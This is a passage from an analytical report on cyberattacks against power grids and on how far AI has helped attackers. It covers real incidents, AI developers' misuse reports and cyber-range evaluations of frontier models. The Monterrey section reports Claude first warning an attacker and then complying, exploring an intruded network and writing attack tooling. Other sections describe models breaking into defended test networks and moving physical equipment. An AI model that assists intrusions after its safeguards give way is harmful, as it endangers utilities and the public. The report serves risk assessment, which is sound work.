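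Disrupting an operation like this takes away the devices hackers use to hide where they are connecting from, which makes their work slower and more visible for a time. Each company whose network they have already entered still has to remove them itself.

### Denmark, May 2023

The attackers in Denmark moved quickly and hit many companies, with little sign of the patience that Volt Typhoon has shown. In May 2023 they broke into the systems of 22 Danish energy companies, 11 of them on the first day, according to SektorCERT, which monitors the networks of Denmark's critical infrastructure. The companies all used similar security equipment, which had a flaw that many had not yet fixed.

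At some companies, the attackers could reach industrial control systems. Several companies disconnected from the internet as a precaution, which kept the attackers out but may have reduced the companies' remote control of their sites. Electricity and heat customers were unaffected.

SektorCERT saw traces that might have pointed to Sandworm but did not claim proof. The security company Forescout later argued that the attacks came in two unrelated waves and that the second was part of a worldwide campaign against anyone with the same unprotected equipment. If Forescout is right, some of the Danish companies were attacked because they had that equipment, not because they were part of an energy system.

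In both Denmark and Poland, many small operators had bought similar equipment and set it up in similar ways, so an intruder who could enter one site could enter many. Grid planners allow for foreseeable events that can cause several failures at once, such as a lightning strike, but a map of the power lines does not show which sites use similar equipment.

### The British power plant

A cyberattack shut down a small British power plant for four days in July 2026. The Telegraph revealed the attack on 22 August and blamed hackers affiliated with the Iranian regime. Stan (2026) reports in *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* that the government has confirmed the incident but has not formally blamed Iran or anyone else and will not name the site.

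The plant was a gas-fired "peaker", which runs for short periods when the grid needs extra power. *Никаких взрывов, только смена IP-адресов* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language account, cites a Financial Times report that put the plant's capacity at about 15 megawatts. At full output for four days, it would have produced about 1,440 megawatt-hours. Many British peakers run only a few hours a week, so the electricity lost was probably a small fraction of that and may have been zero.

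The plant's small size explains why the attack had no wider effect. British demand is tens of gigawatts, and the grid must always be ready to lose a unit many times larger. A government spokesperson said that "at no point was there a risk to the wider energy system", and nothing published since contradicts this. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had apparently received no reports of outages from regulated power station operators, according to The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). This may be because a plant this small falls outside the rules for larger generators.

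Officials have not said how the hackers got in or which devices they reached. It is also unclear who stopped the plant. Antipov points out that the hackers may have shut it down themselves, or that staff may have done so because they no longer trusted its control system. In the second case, the hackers would have caused an outage without being able to operate the plant.

The four days are hard to interpret for the same reason. Staff may have needed the time to repair computers, or to check every setting before they restarted the machinery. *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) quotes James Griffiths, a former adviser at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, as saying that four days could be "quite a quick recovery", depending on the scale of the attack. The owner of a plant that runs a few hours a week might also have seen no reason to hurry.

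The evidence against Iran is partly circumstantial. The United States was at war with Iran and was flying what Britain called defensive operations from British bases. That same month, Iran's Revolutionary Guard had called any base used against Iran a legitimate target. The attack also roughly coincided with a wave of attacks on American water utilities. Markus Mueller, of the industrial security firm Nozomi Networks, told Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, that he had medium confidence that one group was behind both.

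There is reason to be cautious about blaming Iran. It has also been blamed for a huge blackout in Turkey in 2015, which European grid engineers traced to lines that overloaded while others were out of service. In the British case, the government has at least confirmed that a cyber incident happened, but it is still unclear who did it.

### Iran-linked attacks on American energy companies

CyberAv3ngers is the group that American officials most often connect with attacks on industrial equipment, and the US government ties it to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. In November 2023 it began breaking into Israeli-made programmable logic controllers and leaving an anti-Israel message on their screens, according to an advisory published by IC3, the FBI's internet crime reporting centre. The victims were in several US states and in other countries, and the US government later counted at least 75 compromised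 devices. Water utilities are the main users of these controllers, but energy companies use them too.

At that stage the group seemed mostly to want publicity. It targeted whatever equipment it could reach over the internet, and a utility could become a victim because of its controller's brand rather than what the controller did. A defaced screen is a nuisance and may prevent staff from monitoring their equipment, but it does not by itself stop a pump or a generator.

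The attacks became more disruptive during the war of 2026. On 7 April, the day the United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire, six American agencies warned that Iran-affiliated hackers had compromised controllers at water, energy and government sites. The activity had begun by March, according to CSO Online's *Iran‑linked PLC attacks cause real‑world disruption at critical US infra sites* (2026). It had already disrupted operations and cost victims money, according to VPNCentral's *Iran-linked CyberAv3ngers targets water utilities and industrial controllers across the US*.

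The warning covered several sectors, so the disruption may have been at water utilities rather than energy companies. For energy, the safest reading is outcome 1, with outcome 2 likely at some sites. An attack that blacked out an American town would have been hard to keep quiet.

The attacks on water utilities that summer give some idea of what intruders can do with this kind of access. Hackers struck more than 30 community water systems in July, and by early August reports of attempted attacks had come from at least 12 states. Staff lost control of equipment in some places and had to work by hand. Some towns lost water pressure and told residents to boil their water as a precaution. The FBI did not publicly blame Iran. The disruption was local, and staff who could run the equipment manually contained much of it.

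Attacks on energy companies continued into the autumn. On 30 November, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a sustained campaign by CyberAv3ngers against water, wastewater and energy organisations in the United States and Britain in *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026). The group still looked for industrial equipment left reachable from the internet, but it had moved on from defacing screens to manipulating safety controls. Geller (2026), in *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities*, took the findings as a sign that the group was becoming bolder and more destructive.

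The campaign had targets in the British energy sector, where the July shutdown also occurred, but this overlap does not prove that the group was involved in the shutdown. Targeting energy organisations also does not mean that the group tampered with safety controls at a power plant, since most of its known victims have been in the water sector.

The shift still matters more than the number of victims. Safety controls raise an alarm or shut a machine down when pressure, temperature or speed goes beyond a safe limit. Changing them may have no visible effect for weeks. If an ordinary fault then occurs, the machine may keep running when it should have stopped, and a fault that would have stopped output for an hour can injure workers or wreck the equipment. The 2016 attackers in Ukraine apparently wanted something similar when they tried to disable protective relays, but they failed even with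 the backing of a military intelligence service. CyberAv3ngers, by contrast, has largely relied on equipment that its owners could have taken off the internet.

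## Where has AI been found in real attacks?

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts, or short programs, against programmable logic controllers in American industry. They listed energy among the sectors the attackers targeted most. The warning, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), is probably the clearest official statement that attackers are using AI against the type of equipment that runs power stations and substations. (DOE is the Department of Energy and EPA the Environmental Protection Agency.)

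The agencies had observed attackers preparing by looking for poorly protected controllers and using AI to write scripts for breaking into them, which the attackers then quickly improved. The scripts relied on publicly known flaws. The agencies thought the attackers were probably studying particular sites and practising so that they could disrupt them later. It is unclear whether the attackers had already changed data on controllers. In one passage the agencies say attackers were doing this, possibly as a test, but in another they treat it as a future step.

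The agencies also warned that the attacks could stop industrial processes, injure people, damage equipment and cause failures that spread between connected systems, but they did not report that any of this had happened. They named no attacker or victim and reported no power cut. According to Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, several of the agencies referred questions to the White House and the NSA, which did not respond. In July, federal agencies had said that Iran-affiliated hackers were targeting controllers from several manufacturers, including Siemens. The August advisory does not blame Iran, though the July warning makes it an obvious suspect.

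The agencies say AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write such scripts, but they gave no measurements to support this. They may well have intelligence they cannot publish, so their observation that attackers use AI deserves more weight than their estimate of how much it helps.

Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests the security of operational technology, told Greig that the attackers had completed the first half of an operation and that "the second half is cheap once the first half is done". However, the 2016 attackers in Ukraine failed to disable the protective relays at a substation they had already entered.

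### A slow wiper in Poland

The attackers who hit Polish energy sites in December 2025 also attacked a manufacturing company, using a different wiper. CERT Polska concluded that a language model had probably written the wiper's destructive routine, which overwrites files. The routine differed from the rest of the script in structure, style and indentation, which suggests that the rest came from another source. The routine also contained nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write.

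The attackers apparently chose this routine because it looked faster than overwriting each file completely. It was much slower, though it still made files unrecoverable. Testing it against the ordinary approach would have revealed the difference in speed, so the attackers probably used the model's code without checking it properly.

People did the rest of the work, breaking into the company's network, taking administrative control of it and setting the wiper to run on its computers. CERT Polska described the company as an opportunistic target with no link to the other victims and reported no effect on electricity supply. It also reported no signs of AI in the wiper used at the large heat and power plant and at renewable energy sites. The case suggests that a group willing to sabotage energy companies has started using language models and that these models don't always help, but it doesn't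 show AI disrupting an energy company.

### A water utility in Mexico

In January 2026 an unidentified attacker used AI to look for a way into the operational technology of a water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico. This is the best-documented case of its kind at a utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files from the attack, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

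The attacker had already entered the utility's office network and told Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to explore it. Claude found a server that passes data between the office network and the operational technology. Nobody had given it any background on industrial systems, but it identified the server as an important target, read the manufacturer's documentation and tried to log in. The attempts failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the operational technology. No one has reported any effect on the utility's physical operations.

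The attacker, an ordinary data thief, had shown no earlier interest in operational technology and little knowledge of it, and might have overlooked the industrial equipment if Claude had not pointed it out. Claude also wrote a 17,000-line program for use inside the network and revised it as parts failed. Dragos judged that Claude had cut days or weeks of programming to hours. OpenAI's GPT models had a smaller role, analysing the stolen information and writing up the results in Spanish.

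However, Dragos found that the techniques were already well documented in public and that the models added no new capability specific to industrial systems. It said that in its investigations it had not found attackers using autonomous AI to break into and disrupt infrastructure, and that public discussion had sometimes exaggerated the danger. That judgement is based partly on an attack that used models from around the start of 2026, and models have improved since.

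The utility was one of many victims in a campaign against Mexican public bodies. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, uncovered the campaign when it recovered the attacker's records. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* reports that, in those records, 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. That is about five commands per prompt, so a person directed the work and the AI wrote most of the commands. Hackread attributes the campaign to a single hacker, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* attributes it to a small group.

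Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute have both dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media. But Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* reports that Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts involved. The use of AI is therefore better established than the amount of data stolen. Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but later complied.

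### What AI developers have seen

AI companies can sometimes watch misuse as it happens, because attackers send their instructions through the companies' servers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table shows four of the report's hacking cases.

| Who used Claude | What AI did | What people did | Effect on physical operations |
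|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies, mostly after Ukrainian and European targets | Ran much of the campaign and rewrote malicious software that security products had detected | Chose targets and adjusted the automated system | None reported |
| A Chinese-speaking group with about 50 targets, some in energy | Searched for software flaws around the clock and surveyed foreign government networks | Built the system, used its results and took part in break-ins | None reported |
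| Criminals suspected of links to the data-theft group ShinyHunters | Looked for ways into companies and, in one large theft, did nearly all the work | Set the goals and demanded ransoms | None confirmed |
| A French-speaking political activist with 42 targets | Helped write attack software and a search engine for stolen personal data | Chose political targets and published the data | None reported |

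Two of these cases involved energy companies. The Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, had energy companies on its target list, but the break-ins that Anthropic describes were at an education company, a retailer and a government agency. The suspected ShinyHunters criminals got into an energy company and claimed they could remotely control the current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. If that is true, they had access to physical equipment as well as data, but Anthropic did not report that they had changed anyone's charging.

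Some of the operations ran for hours or days with very little supervision, but people still made the decisions that mattered most to them, such as whom to attack and what to do with the results. A person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins, so more autonomous attacks are not necessarily more harmful. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, so these cases show what attackers did with models weaker than the best available.

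Anthropic concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its cases support this for data theft, the goal of most of the attackers. They are weaker evidence about blackouts, because a thief only has to copy the data, while an attacker who wants to cut off electricity has to operate or damage equipment on a grid with its own automatic defences.

Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable, and says they are not typical. A broader sample is the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, an analysis by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that about 67 per cent of these accounts (roughly 560) used AI to write malicious software, but only 6.5 per cent (roughly 54) used it to help them move through a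 network they had already entered. These figures cover only accounts that Anthropic caught, and many of them may never have carried out an attack.

Google has reported that attackers are similarly moving from using AI to help write software to using it to run attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) described malicious software that used AI to change its own behaviour during real operations. The group's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) reported a shift to autonomous attacks. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reported that state-backed hackers and criminals were using teams of AI agents to speed up multi-stage attacks.

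These companies have mixed incentives. Admitting that criminals use its product is embarrassing for a developer, which makes the admission more believable. But a frightening report also advertises the product's capabilities, and Google used its November 2026 announcement to promote its own AI security service.

### How do investigators know that AI was involved?

An AI developer's logs are usually the best evidence because they contain both the user's requests and the model's output. If the model ran commands itself, the logs also show much of the attack. They do not necessarily show who the user was, or whether anyone used the output against a real victim. *Cyber Operation* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a case in which OpenAI could link a ChatGPT account to phishing messages because someone had reportedly sent them from the email address used to register the account.

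Each developer sees only the activity on its own models, and attackers often use several. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) makes this point about its own cases, and the Monterrey attacker split the work between two companies' models. Some of the criminals in Anthropic's cases used stolen access keys, so their activity appeared under the names of legitimate customers. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own computer, leaves no logs with the developer.

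Prompts and scripts recovered from the attacker can fill some of these gaps. In the Mexican case, they showed what each model did and how much the human contributed. But investigators get such material only when an attacker fails to protect it, so the cases known in this much detail probably involve unusually careless attackers.

Some malware contacts a language model while it is running, so investigators can find the prompt inside the program. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an Android program that sent a description of the phone's screen to one of Google's models and acted on the reply. This behavior is firm evidence that the program was built to use AI, but it doesn't show that AI made the program more dangerous.

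Coding style is the weakest evidence. In the same work, Google Threat Intelligence Group said it had "high confidence" that criminals had used AI to find and exploit a previously unknown software flaw. The code had a textbook-like layout, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score for the flaw. Google did not think the criminals had used its own Gemini model, so it had no logs to check. CERT Polska relied on similar clues for the Polish wiper but was more cautious, calling AI authorship likely.

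An invented score or a nonsensical comment is better evidence that AI wrote attack code than tidiness, since people also write tidy code. But an attacker can delete the comments, or copy a routine that someone else produced with AI. Investigators also can't tell from the code's style how many prompts the work took or how much a person corrected. And since AI now writes a large share of ordinary software, finding AI-written code in an attack is weak evidence that the attacker needed AI.

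The August advisory does not explain how the five agencies concluded that AI had generated the scripts. Their evidence could have been logs from a developer, files from an attacker's computer or only the style of the code. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how reliable the finding is, even though it concerns industrial equipment more directly than most of the developers' cases.

### Has AI already caused a blackout?

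No public evidence shows that AI has caused a grid outage. The most recent of the three confirmed blackouts caused by cyberattacks happened in October 2022, seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Models that could write code already existed, but investigators reported no use of AI in that attack.

The more recent incidents in Caracas and several Israeli cities are no stronger evidence of AI use, because neither has yet been established as a cyberattack. In Poland, the AI-written routine was found at the manufacturer, not at the smaller heat and power plant where attackers stopped a turbine.

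Nobody has published evidence that hackers used AI in the July 2026 shutdown of the British power plant, which cut off no customers. Sabin discussed the shutdown in an article about AI making infrastructure easier to attack, but the article's specific evidence of AI came from the American advisory. Nobody outside the investigation can rule out AI use either because, as SecurityWeek points out, official sources have released almost no information.

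AI is more likely to have contributed to physical disruption at American water utilities. The August advisory concerned a type of device that, according to Sabin, was central to that summer's attacks, which affected water pressure in some towns. If the attackers used AI-generated scripts there, AI helped disrupt a public service, but the agencies have not said that they did. On 2 December, Sabin (2026) reported in *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* that researchers had found evidence of Iranian hackers using AI for attacks on critical infrastructure. This evidence makes the use of AI in such attacks more plausible but does not link it to a power cut.

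AI could also contribute to an outage undetected, since attackers can erase the evidence, as they did in Poland. If an attacker used an open-weight model only to understand a manual or plan the attack, the victim's computers might contain no trace of it.

Even clear proof that an attacker used AI would not show how much the AI helped. That depends on uplift, the difference between what the attacker could do with AI and what the same attacker could do without it. Investigators of a real attack can observe only what the attacker did with AI.

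## What can AI models do against industrial systems in tests?

Researchers who test an AI model can record everything it does and repeat the attempt, which investigators of a real attack can rarely do. In 2026 some researchers asked models to plan attacks on industrial systems on paper, some let them attack simulated networks, and one company let them operate real equipment in a laboratory. By December the best models had succeeded at all three tasks. But the tests gave the models a head start and stopped well short of a blackout.

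### Planning an attack on paper

Frenos, a cybersecurity company, gave ten AI models information about industrial targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to work out how an attacker could reach a given objective. It ran nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 of which called for a complete attack plan. Three models produced a successful plan in about 90 per cent of attempts, according to *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026).

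Other models did much worse. Three that Frenos classed as frontier models succeeded in 17.9 to 31.9 per cent of attempts. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2 per cent and the best American open-weight model in 5.2 per cent. If Frenos divided the 2,520 attempts evenly, each model made 252, so chance cannot explain gaps this large. It is odd, though, that a freely downloadable model beat three frontier models. Those three may have refused some requests, or the set-up may have suited them badly. Outsiders cannot check these explanations because Frenos did not name the models.

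Test results probably depend a lot on the harness, the software that gives a model tools and feeds the results back to it. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, told Sabin that the company had used a relatively simple set-up and that a more capable harness could have helped the models. Booz Allen, an American consulting firm that works for the US government, tested 18 models on breaking into a live network. At first only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished, but a cheap harness then closed the gap, according to Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*. A low score in a test like Frenos's is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless.

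A high score is also weak evidence that a model could carry out the attack. Frenos gave the models their information about the target, but a real attacker has to collect it, and the group behind the 2015 Ukrainian blackout took months to do so. Nobody carried out the models' plans either, and a step that looks sound in a plan can fail on the actual machine, much as the AI-written wiper in Poland was slower than it looked.

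Frenos also gains business when operators worry about such attacks. This makes the missing names more of a problem, though it is no reason to dismiss the company's numbers.

A study reported on 1 September 2026 found that Claude could help hackers develop ways to attack programmable logic controllers that water utilities and other industries use (Jones, 2026, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*). The study adds credibility to a warning five US agencies issued less than two weeks earlier that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against such controllers.

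A model can help with an attack without providing uplift, though. To measure uplift, researchers would have to give the same task to similar people with and without the model. The scripts in the agencies' warning relied on publicly known flaws, which a skilled attacker could have exploited without AI. The effect of an attack also depends on what the controller is connected to, because the same device can run a small pump at one site and part of a power station at another.

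### From puzzles to simulated attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has them carry out attacks in simulation. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden flag. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

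A fully automated AI system also did well at a 2025 competition that simulated industrial environments. According to its developer, Alias Robotics, it completed 32 of 34 challenges and came sixth. Its scoring rate over its first 10,000 points was 37 per cent higher than the average of the five best human teams. It led for a while, but Alias Robotics paused it after 24 hours, so its final place may understate how well it did.

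A real attack can require dozens of steps across many computers, but puzzles test only one skill at a time. To test whether models can link such steps, the institute built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attack or defence skills. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a company's office network. An attack on it has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

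AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, has both an office network and operational technology. Mythos Preview could not finish it in April because it got stuck in the office network. AISI pointed out that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking operational technology.

By May the institute had access to a newer version of the same model, which finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that no model had finished it before. The new version also finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as the earlier version.

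Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. But an attacker who can keep trying does not need a high rate. At 30 per cent per attempt, five independent attempts would have an 83 per cent chance of at least one success. A failed attempt on a range only uses computing time, but at a real company it might alert the staff and make the next one harder.

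The Cooling Tower result shows that a model can complete a simulated industrial attack on its own when it starts with access to the network and faces no defenders. That was new in May 2026, but it is a long way from disrupting a working power station.

The institute also measures the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, using the time human experts need for them. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time was doubling every eight months, which is nearly threefold growth a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold growth a year.

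Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. They did so well on the longest tasks, which take an expert up to 12 hours, that the institute could no longer measure their limits reliably. These tasks test general hacking skills, so the trend suggests that models are getting better at the office-network part of an attack, but it is weaker evidence about whether they can operate a substation.

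### Zero Energy, a network with defences

The institute's next ranges were harder. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The designers had planted a weak route for models to find in the earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy.

Two OpenAI models solved it the first time the institute tested them. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

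| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said they had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The models also formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its earlier ranges.

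*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes Zero Energy as a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research and has separate corporate, management and research networks. Despite its name, it does not appear to contain any operational technology. The models' goal was to take administrative control of the Windows computers in the research network. Doing so does not show that a model can operate a breaker or stop a turbine.

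The result still matters for electricity companies, because intruders often enter through the office network, as Volt Typhoon and the data thief in Monterrey did. Mythos Preview also failed in the office part of Cooling Tower in April. If models can now get through a well-protected office network, that part of an attack is easier than it was in the spring.

Zero Energy had many of the protections that security agencies recommend. Administrators had a dedicated workstation, the network signed or encrypted its internal traffic, and software on the computers looked for malicious activity. But it was easier to attack than a real network. No person or AI system responded to suspicious activity, the designers had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it worked poorly in the simulation, and the computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

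A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The range still wasn't easy, since GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but nobody can tell from these runs how often the two newer models would have succeeded without the mistake.

The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, which are meant to block harmful requests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the results therefore show what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. This is the right way to measure capability because safeguards sometimes fail, as Claude's did in the Mexican attacks.

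Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* was more cautious. It found that attackers could use the model to cause meaningful harm to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two results need not conflict, because Zero Energy had a configuration mistake and nobody monitoring it. It was well protected by the standards of earlier ranges, but probably not fully hardened in Irregular's sense.

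Irregular also tested the models on shorter exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94 per cent on those that simulated network attacks, six points below GPT-6 Astra. On Zero Energy, however, one model failed every time and the other succeeded in every completed run. High scores on short exercises are therefore a poor guide to whether a model can finish a long attack, and a small difference between two models can become a large one when every step has to work.

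### Moving real equipment in a laboratory

In October 2026 Booz Allen reported on tests of AI agents in an isolated laboratory with physical industrial equipment. The agents met every objective in eight scenarios, according to *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026). Starting from a breach at the network's edge, they reached an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They navigated unfamiliar systems, adapted when blocked, and moved physical equipment within minutes.

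News coverage has conflated two of these results. Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, reports that it took just over 16 minutes to both breach the control networks and manipulate the equipment. Townsend applies that figure only to reaching a control network, which is the safer reading.

The tests add two things to the institute's results. First, the agents crossed from the edge of a network into its control network, the step Claude had failed at in Monterrey in January. The Monterrey attacker used older models against a utility's own defences, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from better models rather than an easier target. Second, the agents acted on real machinery, which can behave in ways a simulation leaves out.

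However, moving equipment is easier than damaging it or cutting off customers. Control systems exist to move equipment, so a machine that responds to an intruder's instruction is working as designed. Causing lasting damage usually also requires getting past separate protections, which the 2016 attackers in Kyiv failed to do.

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), its report on the earlier network tests, urged the United States to speed up AI-based defence and set binding deadlines for critical infrastructure to prepare. The company would benefit if the government took that advice, because it sells such defences. In June 2026 it announced a partnership with OpenAI to provide AI for defence and national security (Lyons-Burt, 2026, *Booz Allen Hamilton, OpenAI Team Up to Accelerate Secure AI*), and a month later it launched an AI product that detects cyber threats (Edwards, 2026, *Booz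 Allen Adds Vellox Ranger to AI Cyber Defense Suite*).

The results could still be accurate, and the institute, which has no security product to sell, found equally rapid progress in simulation. But Booz Allen chose the scenarios, built the laboratory and decided what counted as an objective. A perfect score in eight scenarios could mean the agents were very capable or the scenarios were fairly easy. Telling which would require harder scenarios that the agents sometimes fail, or a comparison with human experts on the same equipment.

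### What the tests leave out

The tests started and stopped at different points in an attack, so their success rates are not comparable.

| Test | What the models had at the start | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Frenos's attack plans | Information about the target | A complete plan, which nobody carried out |
| Cooling Tower | Access to an undefended network | Completing a simulated industrial attack |
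| Zero Energy | A connection to the network but no login | Administrative control of the research network |
| Booz Allen's laboratory | For the 16-minute result, a breach at the network's edge | The objective of each scenario |

The most important omission from the institute's ranges is human defenders. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower did not penalise a model for actions that would have set off alarms. In April the institute said it would build ranges with monitoring and real-time response. Zero Energy had automated protection by December but still had nobody to respond. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted 15.4 hours, which would have given an alert security team most of a day to notice the model and cut it off.

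Tests should include active defenders for this reason, according to RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. Evading detection may also be one of the models' weaker skills. Irregular scored GPT-6 Astra at 52 per cent for evasion, against 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the score for finding and exploiting software flaws rose from 85 to 100 per cent between the two models. A model that can break into almost anything but is detected half the time would do much better on a test range without defenders than against a staffed control centre.

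Some real networks have almost as few defenders as the test ranges, though, as Volt Typhoon's long stay at the small utility in Littleton suggests. A test without defenders may be fairly realistic for a utility with two computer staff and no night shift, but much less so for a national transmission operator. Defenders who do respond also have to remove every trace of the attack, because a later attacker could use what remains. RAND's researchers saw one AI model build on a different model's earlier progress, which saved time and money.

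The tests also leave out much of the engineering of a real site. Booz Allen's agents coped with industrial systems that were new to them, so unfamiliarity alone may not stop a model for long. But a utility's network contains equipment from different decades and local arrangements that may be known only to one of its engineers. These vary between companies, and such differences hampered the attackers in Ukraine in 2015.

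Zero Energy was a small, tidy simulated range with no old equipment, cloud services or real users, so it is hard to say whether real sites would be harder or easier to attack. The complexity of a real site can confuse an intruder, but old equipment and careless users create openings. Industrial systems can also react badly to unexpected traffic, so a clumsy attack that fails could still disrupt operations by accident. On a simulated range, that attempt would count only as a failure.

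In other respects, the tests understate what models can do. AISI limited models to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) on its earlier ranges, and expected them to do better with more. Zorz notes that a better harness or a person steering the model could also have improved the results on Zero Energy. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

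No published results are given in megawatts or customers without power. An isolated laboratory has no neighbouring power stations to make up for a lost one and no frequency to keep stable. The effect of losing a few power stations also depends on the state of the grid that day, as the Spanish blackout showed. Researchers would have to connect a cyber range to a simulation of the whole grid to find out how an AI-run attack would affect supply, with operators at the controls and crews ready to switch substations by hand. They could also measure how long customers would be without power, which in Ukraine depended mostly on such crews.

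## Does AI remove the obstacles that have kept grid attacks rare?

People who expect AI to cause more blackouts usually argue that attacks on grids have been rare because they took scarce expertise and a lot of time. AI now supplies both, they say, so more attackers will be able to cut off electricity.

AI has reduced the labour of breaking into networks, writing attack software and understanding unfamiliar equipment. But lack of expertise was only one reason attacks have been rare, and AI has done much less to change the others. On present evidence, AI makes more attempts likely, and probably more small disruptions, but does not yet make a long or widespread blackout much easier to cause.

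### Was expertise what attackers lacked?

In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, Alspach (2026) reports that the expertise and effort required have often discouraged hackers from attacking operational technology. Expertise clearly mattered in Ukraine, where the 2015 attackers spent more than six months inside their victims' networks before cutting power.

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, make a similar case about cyberattacks in general. They argue that the supply of skilled people limits the number of attacks, because there are far more weak targets than attackers with time to exploit them. Many organisations with old software and few security staff have therefore been safe only because no attacker had time for them, and they would lose that protection if AI did the skilled work.

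A lack of expertise cannot fully explain why grid attacks are rare. Dragos tracks 26 groups that target operational technology, according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, and investigators have tied the three confirmed blackouts to one of them. Volt Typhoon kept access to some American networks for at least five years without any known disruption. Some of these groups may still lack a necessary skill, but others are probably waiting for a reason to act. Kevin Mandia, the founder of Mandiant, told Axios' *The Big One* (2026) that it "makes no sense to burn the resources of the ultimate offense on everything", and he expects even a very large cyberattack to hit a few targets or one industry.

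Expertise was also becoming more common without AI. According to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, Dragos has found several groups learning how to disrupt physical processes, and it called this "the removal of the last practical barrier" between access and physical harm. That seems too strong, because attackers with access have often failed to do what they intended. But some groups now specialise in breaking in and hand their access to others who know industrial systems. SecureWorld reports that this has cut the time from break-in to disruption from weeks to days, so a fast attack is not by itself evidence of AI.

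### Which obstacles has AI lowered?

| Obstacle | How far AI had lowered it by December 2026 | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled labour for entering office networks | A lot | Real data thefts and simulated company networks |
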